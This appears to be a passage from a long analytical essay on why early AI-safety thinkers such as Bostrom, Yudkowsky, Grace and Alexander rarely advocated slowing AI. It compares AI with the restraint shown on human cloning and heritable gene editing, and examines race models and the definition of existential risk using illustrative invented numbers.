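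Bostrom concluded that people should try to change the order in which technologies arrive by slowing dangerous ones and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. He called this policy differential technological development. In biotechnology, it meant promoting vaccines, drugs and sensors and delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

People who quote only the part of the policy about speeding up protective technologies tend to forget that it also includes deliberate slowing. Bostrom goes much further elsewhere in the same paper, where he imagines that a laboratory has built the first general-purpose nanotechnological assembler, a device that can make almost anything atom by atom, and that defences against its misuse are still some way off. He wants an international coalition to restrict the assembler's use and monitor it thoroughly until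 the defences are ready. If a country refuses to join and persuasion fails, he thinks the coalition should use force, even before that country has attacked anyone. He therefore can't think that worldwide restraint is impossible. It would be strange to call a ban hopeless because a few states would refuse to comply and then plan a war to make them comply, unless one thinks that governments will act only at the last moment.

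Bostrom counted superintelligence among the protective technologies, so he wanted it developed early and didn't propose slowing AI. He argued that people would have to face its dangers "at some point no matter what", and that if it went well, superintelligence could advise on policy and speed up the defences against nanotechnology. He thought nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safe, unless it helped people copy human minds into computers before superintelligence arrived.

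A calculation with invented numbers shows what this argument depends on. Suppose both technologies are certain to arrive, AI has a 30% chance of causing a final catastrophe, and nanotechnology has a 20% chance, which falls to 2% if a well-behaved superintelligence helps.

| Order | Chance of surviving both |
|---|---|
| AI first | 0.70 × 0.98 = 68.6% |
| Nanotechnology first, AI no safer for the delay | 0.80 × 0.70 = 56% |
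| Nanotechnology first, delay cuts the AI risk to 10% | 0.80 × 0.90 = 72% |

Bostrom's order is better if the risk from AI stays the same however long people wait. If people can use the extra time to reduce that risk enough, the other order is better. His argument doesn't settle which is true, but Yudkowsky had already given reasons to think that waiting wouldn't help.

### The policy chapter of *Creating Friendly AI*

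*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) set out a design for an AI that would reliably benefit people. Its last chapter before the appendix assesses three policies, marking regulation and relinquishment with minus signs and "selective support" with a plus sign.

He argued against waiting because faster computers reduce the skill needed to build an AI, until any good programmer could do it and somebody might even do it by accident. Faster computers don't provide the understanding needed to make an AI friendly, so each year of delay would put AI within reach of less capable people without making safety any easier. This is a good reason to keep thinking about safety while computers improve, but a much weaker reason against a delay in which people go on working on safety, since their understanding could grow during it.

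Yudkowsky rated regulation negatively for several reasons. He expected the most advanced projects to have the brightest researchers, who would also be the most likely to solve the safety problem, so he thought a committee would mostly get in their way. He expected legislators to choose rules that sounded strict, such as "unbreakable" laws of robotics like those in Isaac Asimov's stories. Such rules are meant to restrain an AI that resents them, but he thought that if an AI stopped wanting to be friendly, its builders had already failed. He also thought a single official theory would discourage people from looking for a better one.

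He also objected that nobody could enforce the right rules. No court can check whether programmers have been honest with themselves about their AI's goals in the way an inspector can check whether a nanomachine's blueprint is encrypted. He compared such rules to a law requiring well-organised computer code, which would only make bad programmers write code that looked well organised. He preferred informal pressure from people who understood the work.

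The enforcement objection is still serious. The argument about bright researchers is poor, because being good at making a machine powerful doesn't make anyone careful. The argument also fits badly with Yudkowsky's own 2004 warnings about careless builders.

Yudkowsky calls cloning and genetically modified food "noncatalytic" technologies because their opponents can succeed by keeping them rare, even if a few laboratories abroad carry on. He calls AI and nanotechnology "catalytic" because their opponents have to prevent anyone from ever building them.

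He then attacks Joy for repeatedly writing that "we" must give these technologies up. Humanity isn't united enough to be a "we", he says, and if it could agree not to develop AI, it could more easily agree to end world hunger. Even if most countries banned AI, computers would keep improving and bring it within reach of a country that hadn't joined the ban, then of a small faction, and finally of a lone hacker in a basement. He argues that anyone who thinks they can stop this should first get the whole world to give up nuclear weapons, which have hardly any civilian uses.

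He thought a failed attempt to give up the technology would do harm. A ban would drive research out of public view, give the lead to people who cared less about safety and stop the theory of friendly AI from spreading through universities. He allowed that a delay of a few years might be worthwhile, but only if it justified letting an irresponsible group develop the technology first. This is a fair statement of the trade-off, and whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how far behind the irresponsible groups are. If they are ten years behind, the leaders could stop for five and still be ahead.

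Yudkowsky also tried to explain why people disagreed with him. He thought that someone who hears of a threat wants to run the other way, even when a small change of course would be safer. Such a person may reject a 20% risk of extinction in favor of a plan with a 5% chance of escaping the threat altogether and a 95% chance of facing a 90% risk. The plan's overall risk is 85.5%. The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends on the figures, and he had no evidence that relinquishment would make extinction about four times as likely. His explanation also doesn't fit Joy very well, since Joy had looked at the alternatives and given his reasons for thinking they would fail.

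The chapter gave selective support a plus sign because it needs so little agreement. People try to speed up the technology they favor, and the first supporter does some good without waiting for a majority. The Singularity Institute was already doing this, and the chapter recommends supporting the institute as one way to help. That is a reason to check the argument carefully, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

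### Everyone, most people or a few

In *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, Yudkowsky (2008) turned the same preference into a general scheme that sorts strategies by how many people have to cooperate. The chapter appeared in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection that Bostrom edited with the astronomer Milan Ćirković.

| Kind of strategy | What it needs | What it could achieve |
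|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | Everybody, because one small group can defeat it | Halting a technology |
| Majoritarian | Most members of a large group, such as a legislature or the world's governments | Slowing a technology down |
| Local | Enough talent, money and determination in one place | Speeding a technology up |

He thought unanimous strategies were unworkable. Majoritarian ones sometimes succeed, but they take decades and a good deal of luck, and history books mislead people because they mainly record the movements that won. He wrote that raising a hundred million dollars is hard, but far easier than achieving worldwide political change.

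The right strategy for AI depends on how much damage one group can do. If it takes many bad AIs to cause a global disaster, it is enough for most researchers to be careful, and laws could help by making them report their safety plans or by punishing them for harm. If one AI can quickly become powerful enough to decide everybody's future, careful behaviour by most researchers isn't enough, though a single success might be. Yudkowsky thought such sudden jumps in intelligence were likely, so he wanted a single group to build a friendly AI first and get it right on the first attempt. If the jumps didn't happen, he thought people could still switch to a strategy that relies on most researchers being careful.

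The same belief about sudden jumps supports both halves of his position. If AI can improve that abruptly, relinquishment looks hopeless because a single violation is fatal, and a small private project looks sufficient. Someone who expected AI to improve gradually would have less reason to accept either conclusion. He also does not address a danger in a plan that needs only a few people. Any small group that believes it is the careful one can adopt the plan, and several such groups would then be racing each other.

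The chapter also asks whether people should enhance human intelligence first and leave AI to their cleverer successors. Yudkowsky had considered working on enhancement at the start of his career but decided against it because he thought it would come too late. Scanning a brain into a computer and improving it would probably take more computing power and brain science than building an AI from scratch, much as building a jumbo jet is easier than breeding a bird of the same size. Large changes to a brain might drive its owner mad, small ones wouldn't produce anyone cleverer than the best living scientists, and he feared that regulators would forbid the experiments. He wasn't very confident about this and said he might change jobs if somebody found a better method. He was a committed transhumanist, but he put AI ahead of enhancement for reasons of timing and safety.

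The Singularity Institute's public position became a little milder after 2001, when Yudkowsky called relinquishment "implausible to the point of impossibility". *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) briefly answered Joy's call for restrictions. It argued that the enormous benefits well-designed AI could bring, together with the competitive advantages, would make a restrictive treaty "difficult to enforce". The paper still concluded that friendly AI should be built, but it also called for research on international cooperation and on avoiding an arms race. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the institute soon afterwards, included differential technological development among the possible strategies in *AI Risk and Opportunity*.

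### Human cloning and heritable gene editing

None of these writers tested very thoroughly the claim that useful technologies always get built, but human enhancement has since provided a test. If the claim were true, we would expect someone to have cloned a person after Dolly the sheep, and to have changed the genes of future children after the invention of precise gene editing.

At the start of 2026, almost twenty-nine years after Dolly, there was still no confirmed human clone. In December 2002 Clonaid, a company linked to the Raëlian religious movement, announced the birth of a cloned girl but never produced any evidence. The Council of Europe drew up a binding ban on human cloning in 1998, and the United Nations passed a non-binding declaration against it in 2005. The United States has no federal law against it. Related research continued, and in 2013 researchers in Oregon took stem cells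 from cloned human embryos. A Chinese team announced two cloned monkeys in January 2018.

Gene editing is a harder case for believers in restraint, because someone has used it on embryos that became children. CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place, became available in 2012. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until the method was safe and society broadly agreed. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to disable the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. The girls' father had HIV, but clinics could already prevent a father from passing the virus on, so the twins gained little. The edits didn't reproduce the natural mutation that protects some people from HIV, and probably didn't reach every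 cell. A third edited child was born in 2019.

A Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison, and in 2021 China made it a crime to implant an edited or cloned human embryo, although many people had expected the country to race ahead. Françoise Baylis and colleagues surveyed national policies in 2020 and found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant rules prohibited heritable editing, a few with exceptions, and that none expressly allowed it. In the United States, a clause that Congress first put in the budget in 2015 stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications to use heritable editing.

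Pressure on these rules was growing by 2025. In May three international organisations for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium. A few months later Preventive, a San Francisco company, announced that it had raised about $30 million to research heritable editing. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that its backers included Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Preventive said it would establish whether the method was safe before trying it on anybody. At the start of 2026 He's three children were still the only publicly known people with deliberately edited genes that they could pass on.

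This record supports Yudkowsky's distinction between the two kinds of technology well. He had said that a backlash might keep cloning secretive, expensive and rare, and it did. He had also said that opponents can't prevent every attempt, and they failed to prevent some attempts at gene editing. But the record weakens the broader claim that a useful technology will spread whatever people decide. States competed in biology throughout these years and no treaty bound them all, yet nearly all held back. Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, later listed human cloning and genetic modification among technologies that people had slowed down.

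Human cloning and heritable editing may have been easy to give up. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 reconstructed eggs, and few parents want to take such odds with a child. Most couples who carry a genetic disease can avoid passing it on by embryo selection, so heritable editing offers them little. The restraint was also narrow, much as Kurzweil recommended, which made it easier to accept because people could keep most of the technology's benefits. Scientists went on editing embryos in the laboratory and cells in patients, and in 2023 British and American regulators approved a CRISPR treatment for sickle cell disease.

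### How far AI resembles gene editing

AI resembles heritable genome editing in several ways that matter for enforcement. Forbidden and permitted work use much the same methods, so an inspector has to know what a project is for as well as what equipment it has. States compete in both fields. A fairly small group of experts does the most advanced work in each, so their disapproval has considerable influence. After He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited babies in 2018, his university dismissed him and scientists around the world condemned him.

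AI is much harder to give up than anything McKibben or the bioethicists asked people to forgo, because the incentives are very different. An edited child takes twenty years to grow up, and any advantage she has belongs to her, whereas a better AI model can earn money within weeks, and its profits pay for the next one. Companies and armies that give up AI lose something they want now, and they have no substitute that offers most of the benefit, as embryo selection does for gene editing.

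A single violation could also matter far more in AI than in gene editing. He Jiankui's experiment wronged three children, and governments had time to punish him and tighten their laws. If Yudkowsky was right about sudden jumps in intelligence, nobody would have time to respond after the first hostile superintelligence appeared. If dangerous systems instead appear gradually, an early violation might do limited damage and lead to stricter rules, as happened in China after He's experiment.

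In one respect AI is easier to control than gene editing. He Jiankui needed a few colleagues, some standard equipment and a fertility clinic, and he hid the work from almost everyone. Companies train the most capable AI models on many thousands of specialised chips, which only a few firms can make, in data centres that use enormous amounts of electricity. Bostrom had claimed that some people will always evade a ban, except when the technology needs large industrial plants, and today's most advanced AI comes close to that exception. Yudkowsky's lone hacker is still far from being able to train such a model, though that may change as chips and methods improve. The hacker can already copy a finished model if someone steals or publishes it, which is the danger that Joy saw in biological weapons.

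These differences matter less for a limited delay than for a permanent ban, which has to hold against every later improvement in chips and methods. Restraint on gene editing has mostly taken the form of limited delays. In March 2019, eighteen scientists and ethicists called for a worldwide moratorium in *Nature*. They said they did not mean a permanent ban, and asked governments to hold back until certain conditions were met.

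## Why early AI safety rarely considered slowing AI

The scientists who proposed a moratorium on heritable gene editing were only asking their colleagues to wait. People who feared AI could have made the same request of AI researchers at any time after 2000. Few did until the end of 2022, even though many believed that a badly designed superintelligence would kill everyone.

Katja Grace, who runs the research group AI Impacts, gave the best-known description of this gap in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She wrote that people worried about extinction from AI had historically "dismissed and ignored" the idea of actively slowing it down. In her parody of the usual conversation, some people propose to design a godlike AI of perfect goodness, work on it for fifteen years and give up. When somebody suggests trying to stop the dangerous AI instead, they answer that this would mean coordinating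 a lot of people, and they aren't delusional. Grace thought these people were applying very different standards of ambition to the two projects.

Her evidence came from her own conversations. She called it a "one-person window" into a large community and acknowledged that things might be different in Washington, or even elsewhere in Berkeley. She said that many people tried not to speed AI up, and that some discussed moving effort towards safer kinds of research or coordinating a slowdown later. But she found no straightforward effort to slow AI at the time.

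Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog is popular with rationalists, gave a rather different impression four months earlier. He wrote that the movement asked itself "a lot" why it didn't oppose AI companies, and he linked to two posts in favour of slowing AI. Both accounts could be accurate, since people can keep raising a question without starting work on it.

### Rivals, China and friends in the industry

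Alexander's "Why Not Slow AI Progress?", published on Astral Codex Ten in August 2022, opens by describing a world in which Exxon and Greenpeace belong to one happy community and go to the same parties. Alexander said AI was like this. Two of the biggest safety teams worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, the two biggest companies trying to make AI more capable. People worried about AI risk had helped found both companies, and then Anthropic, which raised $580 million, mostly from rationalists and effective altruists.

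His main argument against slowing was that it would put less careful people in the lead. A campaign to shame AI companies would do the most harm to those that respond to shaming. He asked whether readers would prefer OpenAI to build superintelligence in 2040, Facebook in 2044 or China in 2048. He made up the dates, and he admitted that with thirty extra years instead of four, safety research might improve so much that even sceptics would use it. The argument therefore depends heavily on the length of the delay, which he didn't try to estimate.

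Regulation might bind every American company, but not China. Alexander thought an agreement with China sounded "really hard". When he said so to people who worked on AI policy, they asked whether it was harder than solving the alignment problem, the technical problem of making a superintelligence want what people want, and he conceded the point.

He also wanted to keep the companies' goodwill, because they paid for safety teams and gave them access to the latest models. The field also recruited from the wider pool of AI researchers, who might come to see AI safety the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists. Fear of alienating these groups affected what people were willing to say. In *What just happened?*, a later retrospective, a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021 describes rereading an old post about the field's reluctance to criticise AI companies and finding that they had strongly downvoted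 it, probably because they were scared of alienating OpenAI.

Grace replied that asking for caution doesn't betray AI researchers, who don't want to die either. In a survey, the median machine learning researcher had put the chance that AI would destroy humanity at 5–10%. The companies might still punish people who campaigned against them, but she thought it wrong to call the campaigners disloyal. Plenty of people outside AI safety could also argue for slowing AI, and they had no friendships with the companies to lose. This last point is hard to answer, because Alexander had given a good reason for safety researchers at OpenAI to keep quiet, but not for anyone else to.

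Grace had also heard that regulators knew too little about advanced AI to regulate it well. She answered that slowing a whole field takes much less understanding than steering it, and that clumsy rules often slow things down. Other people thought fast progress was safer, because if researchers left easy improvements unmade, somebody might later make them all at once, and the sudden jump would be more dangerous than steady progress. According to *What just happened?*, people had discussed such an "overhang" since at least a 2008 debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson, but later used the idea to defend speeding up whichever part of AI they worked on.

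An older reason was that AI might protect people from other catastrophes. Grace quotes a 2015 text by Nick Beckstead, a philosopher and effective altruist grantmaker, who found that faster progress could easily reduce the world's total exposure to the most extreme risks. Beckstead's argument is close to Bostrom's reason for wanting superintelligence before nanotechnology, and has the same weakness.

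### Motives that people rarely stated

Grace suspected that some motives were less respectable. Someone who expects AI to cure ageing may be reluctant to accept a delay that would matter little to future generations but that they might not survive. Working out how minds function is also fascinating, and trying to stop other people's work is unpleasant. The phrase "slow down AI" made some people think of sabotage or terrorism, so they dropped the subject before they considered more ordinary options, such as shared rules for when a company should stop and check a model.

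Grace also noticed that people who appreciated what technology had done for humanity found it painful to seem to side with the Luddites. The enhancement debate may have contributed to this discomfort. In a 2002 strategy paper that Gleiberman quotes, Hughes called the critics of transhumanism "bio-luddites", and people who have used a word as an insult are likely to avoid earning it themselves. Grace answered that a person can want a high-tech utopia and leave out a technology that would probably kill everyone, just as they would leave out radioactive toothpaste.

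But people may fear being called Luddites for strategic reasons, such as protecting the field's reputation, rather than because of a transhumanist past. Grace quotes Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, who predicted that a push for regulation would fail and would make AI researchers see the safety community as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever".

Grace's most useful suggestion was a "weak guess" that people who think about AI risk tend to treat any force greater than zero as unlimited. In her account, they treat a temporary halt as no halt at all, and call a rule worthless if it won't stop every dangerous project. She admitted that this might be unfair, but it describes much of Yudkowsky's case against relinquishment in *Creating Friendly AI*. He did see some value in a short delay.

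### When a race is worth running

The argument about rivals assumes that the side that falls behind loses. Grace examined this with three simple games, in each of which two players decide whether to build something. Building costs one unit. In an ordinary arms race, a player who builds while the other doesn't takes everything the other has, which is worth ten units. In the "suicide race", both players lose their ten units if anyone builds. In the third game, building causes this disaster half the time, and the rest of the time the players get the results of the arms race. One player's payoffs are:

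| What happens | Arms race | Suicide race | 50% chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only this player builds | 9 | −11 | −1 |
| Only the rival builds | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Both build | −1 | −11 | −6 |

In the arms race, each player does better by building, whatever the other does. In the suicide race, building is always worse, even after the rival has started, when joining in only wastes a unit. In the third game, each player should copy the other, and both do best if neither builds. Grace concluded that people who think AI is very dangerous can't assume they are in an arms race.

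She said the numbers were made up, so we can test how much depends on them by varying *p*, the chance of disaster. Building alone is worth 9 − 20*p*, which is positive only if *p* is below 45%. If the rival is already building, joining in is worth −1 − 10*p* and staying out is worth −10, so joining is better if *p* is below 90%. With these numbers, someone who puts the risk at 10% is still in an arms race.

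In these numbers, however, extinction is no worse than losing to the rival. If extinction is instead a loss of 100 units and everything else stays the same, building alone stops being worthwhile at a risk of about 8%. The upper limit stays at 90%, because in this model the rival's project is just as likely to kill everyone whether or not a second player joins. Between 8% and 90%, the right choice depends on what the rival does. Alexander's question about China therefore remains important, but unlike in an arms race, a government that could show it had stopped would give the other a selfish reason to stop too.

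Grace also made a spreadsheet in which each side divides its effort between safety and speed. In one example, the rival puts everything into speed and has slightly worse values. Unsafe AI has a 7% chance of causing doom and another 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. A player who puts everything into safety is certain to lose the race, but half of their safety work also benefits the rival. In this model they should still do it, because making the rival's AI much safer is worth more than a chance of winning with an unsafe one. The result depends on the rival using the safety research, which it might not do if it is in a hurry. Grace claimed only that it isn't obvious who should race, and the model supports that.

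### Three explanations

There are three plausible explanations for why people in AI safety so rarely worked on slowing AI. They may have rejected the idea because they identified as transhumanists, or because they judged that it would fail or backfire. They may also have started from a belief that nobody can stop a useful technology. These explanations predict different things:

| Explanation | Who should reject slowing | What they should think of a short delay |
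|---|---|---|
| Transhumanist identity | Mainly people with a transhumanist past | Unwelcome even if it works, because it postpones the benefits |
| Strategic judgement | Anyone with similar beliefs about rivals and AI companies | Welcome if the rivals stop too |
| Belief that technology can't be stopped | Anyone with this belief, about every useful technology | Hardly worth attempting |

The founders' early writing doesn't fit the first explanation well. In 2002 Bostrom, then chair of the transhumanist association, was prepared to see force used to hold back nanotechnology until defences were ready. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), he calculated that settling our part of the universe one second later would lose more than 10²⁹ possible lives. He still put safety ahead of speed, because an existential catastrophe would lose all future lives rather than a few seconds' worth. He thought that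 cutting the risk by one percentage point was worth a delay of over ten million years. A transhumanist who followed this reasoning should have welcomed any pause that made AI slightly safer.

Bostrom also said in the same paper that anyone who cares mainly about people already alive has a reason to want speed as well as safety, since the benefits might otherwise come too late for those people. This exception fits Grace's suspicion, because it means transhumanism could make someone impatient, depending on whose future they cared about.

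People without a transhumanist past provide another test. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell considered a ban on general-purpose AI and thought it would be very hard to achieve, because the technology was worth too much money and most progress happened on whiteboards, so nobody would know which ideas to forbid. These strategic reasons are much like Yudkowsky's, though Russell had taken no part in the transhumanist associations. Russell did think some research could be controlled, and in the same book he gave the restraint on human genetic engineering as an example. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, wasn't opposed to stopping. Alexander's essay on Astral Codex Ten quotes him imagining a pause close to superintelligence, during which the world's best mathematicians would study the systems.

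The third explanation fits some texts and not others. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that people can't simply decide not to build AGI, because the chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better methods. He expected that two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well. He thought that if all the powerful companies held back, this would only postpone the deadline, though postponement was what supporters of slowing AI wanted.

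In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom repeated his technological completion conjecture. He also described how scientists facing a funding cut protest that somebody will do the work anyway. He wasn't persuaded, and remarked that people almost never call it futile to increase a field's funding. So Bostrom, who stated the belief that technology will be developed anyway most carefully, didn't think it made slowing pointless. His description also suggests that the belief is common among scientists in general, so people in AI safety needn't have got it from transhumanism.

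The belief is also too strong as a claim about the past. Besides human cloning, Grace lists vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that she says kills 500,000 people a year. American regulators banned human trials of these vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s. Progress can be slow even when nobody is trying to stop it. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but no one seriously tried to make a drug from it until 1939.

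Surveys could help to separate the explanations if they recorded the same people's views on human enhancement and on slowing AI, but no published survey from these years seems to have done so. The regular surveys of LessWrong readers and effective altruists mostly covered demographics, general beliefs and which causes to support. Strong support for enhancement among LessWrong readers wouldn't settle the matter, because they might have rejected slowing AI for Alexander's reasons.

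Strategic judgement explains most of what people wrote. One of its premises, that a rival will build AI whatever anyone else does, came from the belief that technology can't be stopped. Transhumanism probably had more influence on what people hoped AI would bring. *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, a LessWrong reply to Alexander that borrows his heading, argues that safety researchers and the people building AI share an underlying belief that humanity should aim for a technological utopia and that AGI is the best tool for creating one. They disagree mainly about how hard AGI is to make safe. Environmentalists and oil companies don't share a goal like this. Someone who wants cures and space travel but doubts that they require AGI loses much less by waiting for it, and the reply calls for more such people.

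### What historians and social scientists found

Academic studies of the field explain the origins of its ideas better than they explain why individuals rejected slowing AI. For *Cosmos-Politanism*, a 2024 history of transhumanist ideas about world order, the political theorists Bell and Taillandier studied published writings, personal papers and the archive of the Extropians' mailing list. They found that Bostrom broke with most earlier transhumanists by asking states to coordinate against existential risks, even if this meant overriding national sovereignty. This is evidence against attributing a refusal to regulate AI simply to libertarian transhumanism. They also found that transhumanists across the political spectrum gave scientific or economic elites a leading role in choosing humanity's future. Yudkowsky's early preference for one small, careful team over a campaign that needed millions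 of supporters is consistent with this view.

In an earlier essay, *From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat*, Taillandier distinguishes libertarian, liberal and conservative visions of the posthuman, and connects the conservative concern with preserving intelligence and civilisation to the idea of existential risk. On her account, transhumanism had become more cautious, so a transhumanist background could have led someone either to favour or to oppose slowing AI.

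Gleiberman comes closest to the identity explanation. Drawing on the movement's own texts, she argues that talk of safety served to promote the technologies it warned about, largely by presenting them as inevitable, which ruled out bans before anyone had discussed them. She quotes Bostrom saying in 2018 that superintelligence will happen unless some cataclysm destroys us first, which leaves only the question of how to make it go well. She is right that this ignores the possibility that people might decide not to build it. But she treats the omission as a tactic, which the texts can't establish, because someone who sincerely believed that AI was coming and was frightened of it would have said the same thing.

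Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues took a more sociological approach in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). They argued that the field's online forums, career advice, forecasts, research and prize competitions had joined several overlapping groups into one community with shared convictions. This weakens the test that relies on newcomers, because a student who had never heard of the Extropians could read the forums, take the career advice and come to believe within a few months that sensible people don't try to slow AI.

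### Whether the dismissal was reflexive

Neither the founders nor Alexander dismissed slowing AI without considering it. Yudkowsky discussed relinquishment at length in 2001, and some of his reasons for rejecting it were good. Alexander went through several ways of slowing AI, including rules that would let three large companies do the research very slowly, and said he would set aside his libertarian objections if necessary.

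Grace agreed with another writer that there had been something close to a taboo, and the word is fairer to the ordinary conversations she describes, where people said "of course not" and changed the subject. By then the old conclusion also needed reconsidering, because the lone hacker Yudkowsky had imagined could not build the most capable AI. According to *What just happened?*, OpenAI scaled up the training of GPT-3, its 2020 language model, to 10,000 specialised chips. Only a few organisations could afford that many, so there were far fewer people to persuade or regulate than Yudkowsky had supposed in 2001.

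## Why the founders accept a pause but not permanent forgoing

By 2023 Yudkowsky was asking governments for the worldwide halt that he had once called close to impossible, but he still wanted people to build superintelligence one day. He and Bostrom disagree about how long people should wait, but both would regard it as a terrible loss to decide never to build it, whatever people later learned about making it safe. That judgment follows from how Bostrom defined existential risk in 2002.

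### Survival without progress

The second half of Bostrom's definition, about outcomes that "permanently and drastically curtail" the potential of intelligent life, doesn't require anybody to die. People need only lose for good the chance of a much better future, and they might live comfortably after losing it. Bostrom sorted existential disasters into four classes:

| Class | What happens |
|---|---|
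| Bang | Intelligent life from Earth dies out fairly suddenly, through an accident or an attack |
| Crunch | Human life continues but can never develop into posthumanity |
| Shriek | Posthumans appear, but their world contains only a narrow part of what is possible and desirable |
| Whimper | A posthuman civilisation gradually and irrevocably loses the things we value |

A world that gave up technical progress forever would suffer a crunch, because people could never become posthuman. A permanent ban on superintelligence alone would be a crunch only if people couldn't become posthuman in another way, such as through genetic engineering. But Bostrom and Yudkowsky had long hoped that superintelligence would bring about most of that change.

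Bostrom imagined that a crunch could be caused by a fundamentalist religious or ecological movement that comes to dominate the world and uses surveillance or mind control to make its rule impossible to overthrow. His example was *Brave New World*, which Kass had used to show where enhancement leads. The novel gives some support to both readings, since Huxley's rulers engineer their subjects and also suppress science.

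The word "permanently" matters because Bostrom counted a worldwide dark age as an "endurable" disaster if it eventually passed, since humanity could recover from it. He also thought crunches were much less likely than bangs, and said that people should look at them more closely if progress ever slowed substantially.

Bostrom wrote that without technology, the chance of avoiding an existential disaster would be nil, because failing to develop a technological civilisation is itself such a disaster. This is true by his definition of the term, but it doesn't show that a life without further technology would be bad.

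Bostrom restated the idea in 2013 in "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority". He now called a risk existential if it could make intelligent life from Earth die out too early, or could ruin for good most of its potential for "desirable future development". What he had earlier called a "crunch" became "permanent stagnation", in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, a level of economic productivity and control over nature close to the highest that is feasible. Civilisation might collapse and never recover, collapse repeatedly, or stop advancing. The new wording no longer mentions posthumans, but the paper also argued that permanently ruling out any transformation of human biology might be an existential catastrophe.

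### Why safety comes before speed

Bostrom thinks stagnation would be a catastrophe, but his values still favor patience, because "Astronomical Waste" argues that even a small reduction in existential risk is worth an enormous delay. If a good future would last a billion years, a twenty-year pause loses only two millionths of 1% of it.

The rule of thumb in the 2002 paper, which Bostrom called "Maxipok", has the same effect. The rule is to maximise the probability of an "okay" outcome, meaning any outcome without an existential disaster. Since an okay outcome still counts if it arrives late, a pause can do harm under this rule only if it exposes people to other dangers while they wait or never ends.

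Bostrom admitted in both papers that the interests of people already alive complicate this. He wrote in 2002 that if a desirable future has to include most of them, even a smooth transition eighty years later would count as an existential disaster unless medicine or freezing preserved them until then. He left open whether it has to include them, and came back to the question much later.

### The ideal inside the definition

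In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) object that this definition assumes a contested view of a good future. It would put a billion years of sustainable and fair human life without major technological progress in the same class as extinction in a nuclear war. They trace this result to three beliefs: transhumanism, total utilitarianism (the view that we should maximise the total well-being of everyone who ever lives) and strong longtermism, which gives priority to effects on the far future in at least some decisions.

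Cremer and Kemp also present evidence that few people hold these beliefs. In one survey, only 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the wider family to which utilitarianism belongs. When the World Transhumanist Association surveyed its members in 2007, 90% of the 760 who responded were men. Cremer and Kemp accept that an unpopular belief may be true, but they object that a small group has put its own values into what looks like a neutral measure of danger, and that governments have begun to use it. A post on the EA Forum, *Existential risk is badly named*, makes a narrower point that is harder to dispute. Nearly every ethical view gives us reason to prevent extinction, but the importance of preventing stagnation depends on which developments are desirable and how desirable they are.

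This objection is most useful to the critics of enhancement. McKibben wanted society to decide that it had enough technology of a certain kind. If society did so and kept to that decision forever, the result would be an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense.

One reply is that things in the same class need not be equally bad. Bostrom's typology counts a fatal car crash as terminal for one person and a genocide as terminal for a people, and nobody thinks they are equally bad. The reply is correct, but it doesn't help much if we count lives as Bostrom did. Cremer and Kemp cite an estimate that at least 10¹⁶ people could live in the future if humanity stays on Earth, and another that a civilisation spread among the stars could run 10⁵⁸ happy simulated lives. By those estimates, a long and contented future on Earth would achieve only a tiny fraction of what was possible.

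Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) suggests a factual reply. It puts the risk of extinction from natural causes at about 1 in 10,000 per century. If that risk stayed constant, humanity would have about a 37% chance of surviving a million years and practically no chance of surviving a billion. The peaceful billion years would therefore probably require some new technology, such as better ways to deflect asteroids and stop pandemics, but it's not obvious that they would require superintelligence.

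Bostrom's best reply, from the 2013 paper, is that we may be badly confused about what is valuable, so we should preserve and if possible improve our ability to recognise value and steer towards it. This doesn't depend on transhumanism, because even someone who doubts that posthuman lives are better than ours has a reason not to settle the question for every later generation. But it is an argument for keeping the option to build a superintelligence, and a superintelligence might remove the option to stay as we are.

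The reply also does less damage to McKibben's case than it seems to. A society that reviews its refusals, as the Amish do, keeps the choice open for as long as it survives. Under Bostrom's 2013 wording, that society would still be stagnant if it never reached maturity. A definition based on losing the ability to choose would be fairer to the critics and would still cover the unbreakable world government that Bostrom feared.

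### An invented example

Cremer and Kemp recommend studying extinction risk separately from the ethics of which futures are good. A small calculation with invented numbers shows the effect this separation can have.

Suppose a future with safe superintelligence is worth 1 and a catastrophe is worth 0. Suppose also that building superintelligence now has a 30% chance of ending in catastrophe. A twenty-year halt would cut that to 10%, but each year of waiting would carry a 0.1% chance of catastrophe from some other cause. A future in which nobody ever builds superintelligence is worth *s*, which already accounts for whatever else may go wrong in it.

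| Option | Value |
|---|---|
| Build now | 0.70 |
| Halt for twenty years, then build | 0.999²⁰ × 0.90 ≈ 0.88 |
| Never build | *s* |

The halt is better than building now if it is sure to end. Suppose instead that it has a chance *q* of becoming permanent. Its value is then about (1 − *q*) × 0.88 + *q* × *s*, and the answer depends on how good the world without superintelligence would be:

| Value of *s* | Best option if the halt is sure to end | Chance of permanence above which building now beats the halt |
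|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Halt, then build | About 21% |
| 0.5 | Halt, then build | About 48% |
| 0.8 | Halt, then build | None |
| 0.9 | Never build | None |

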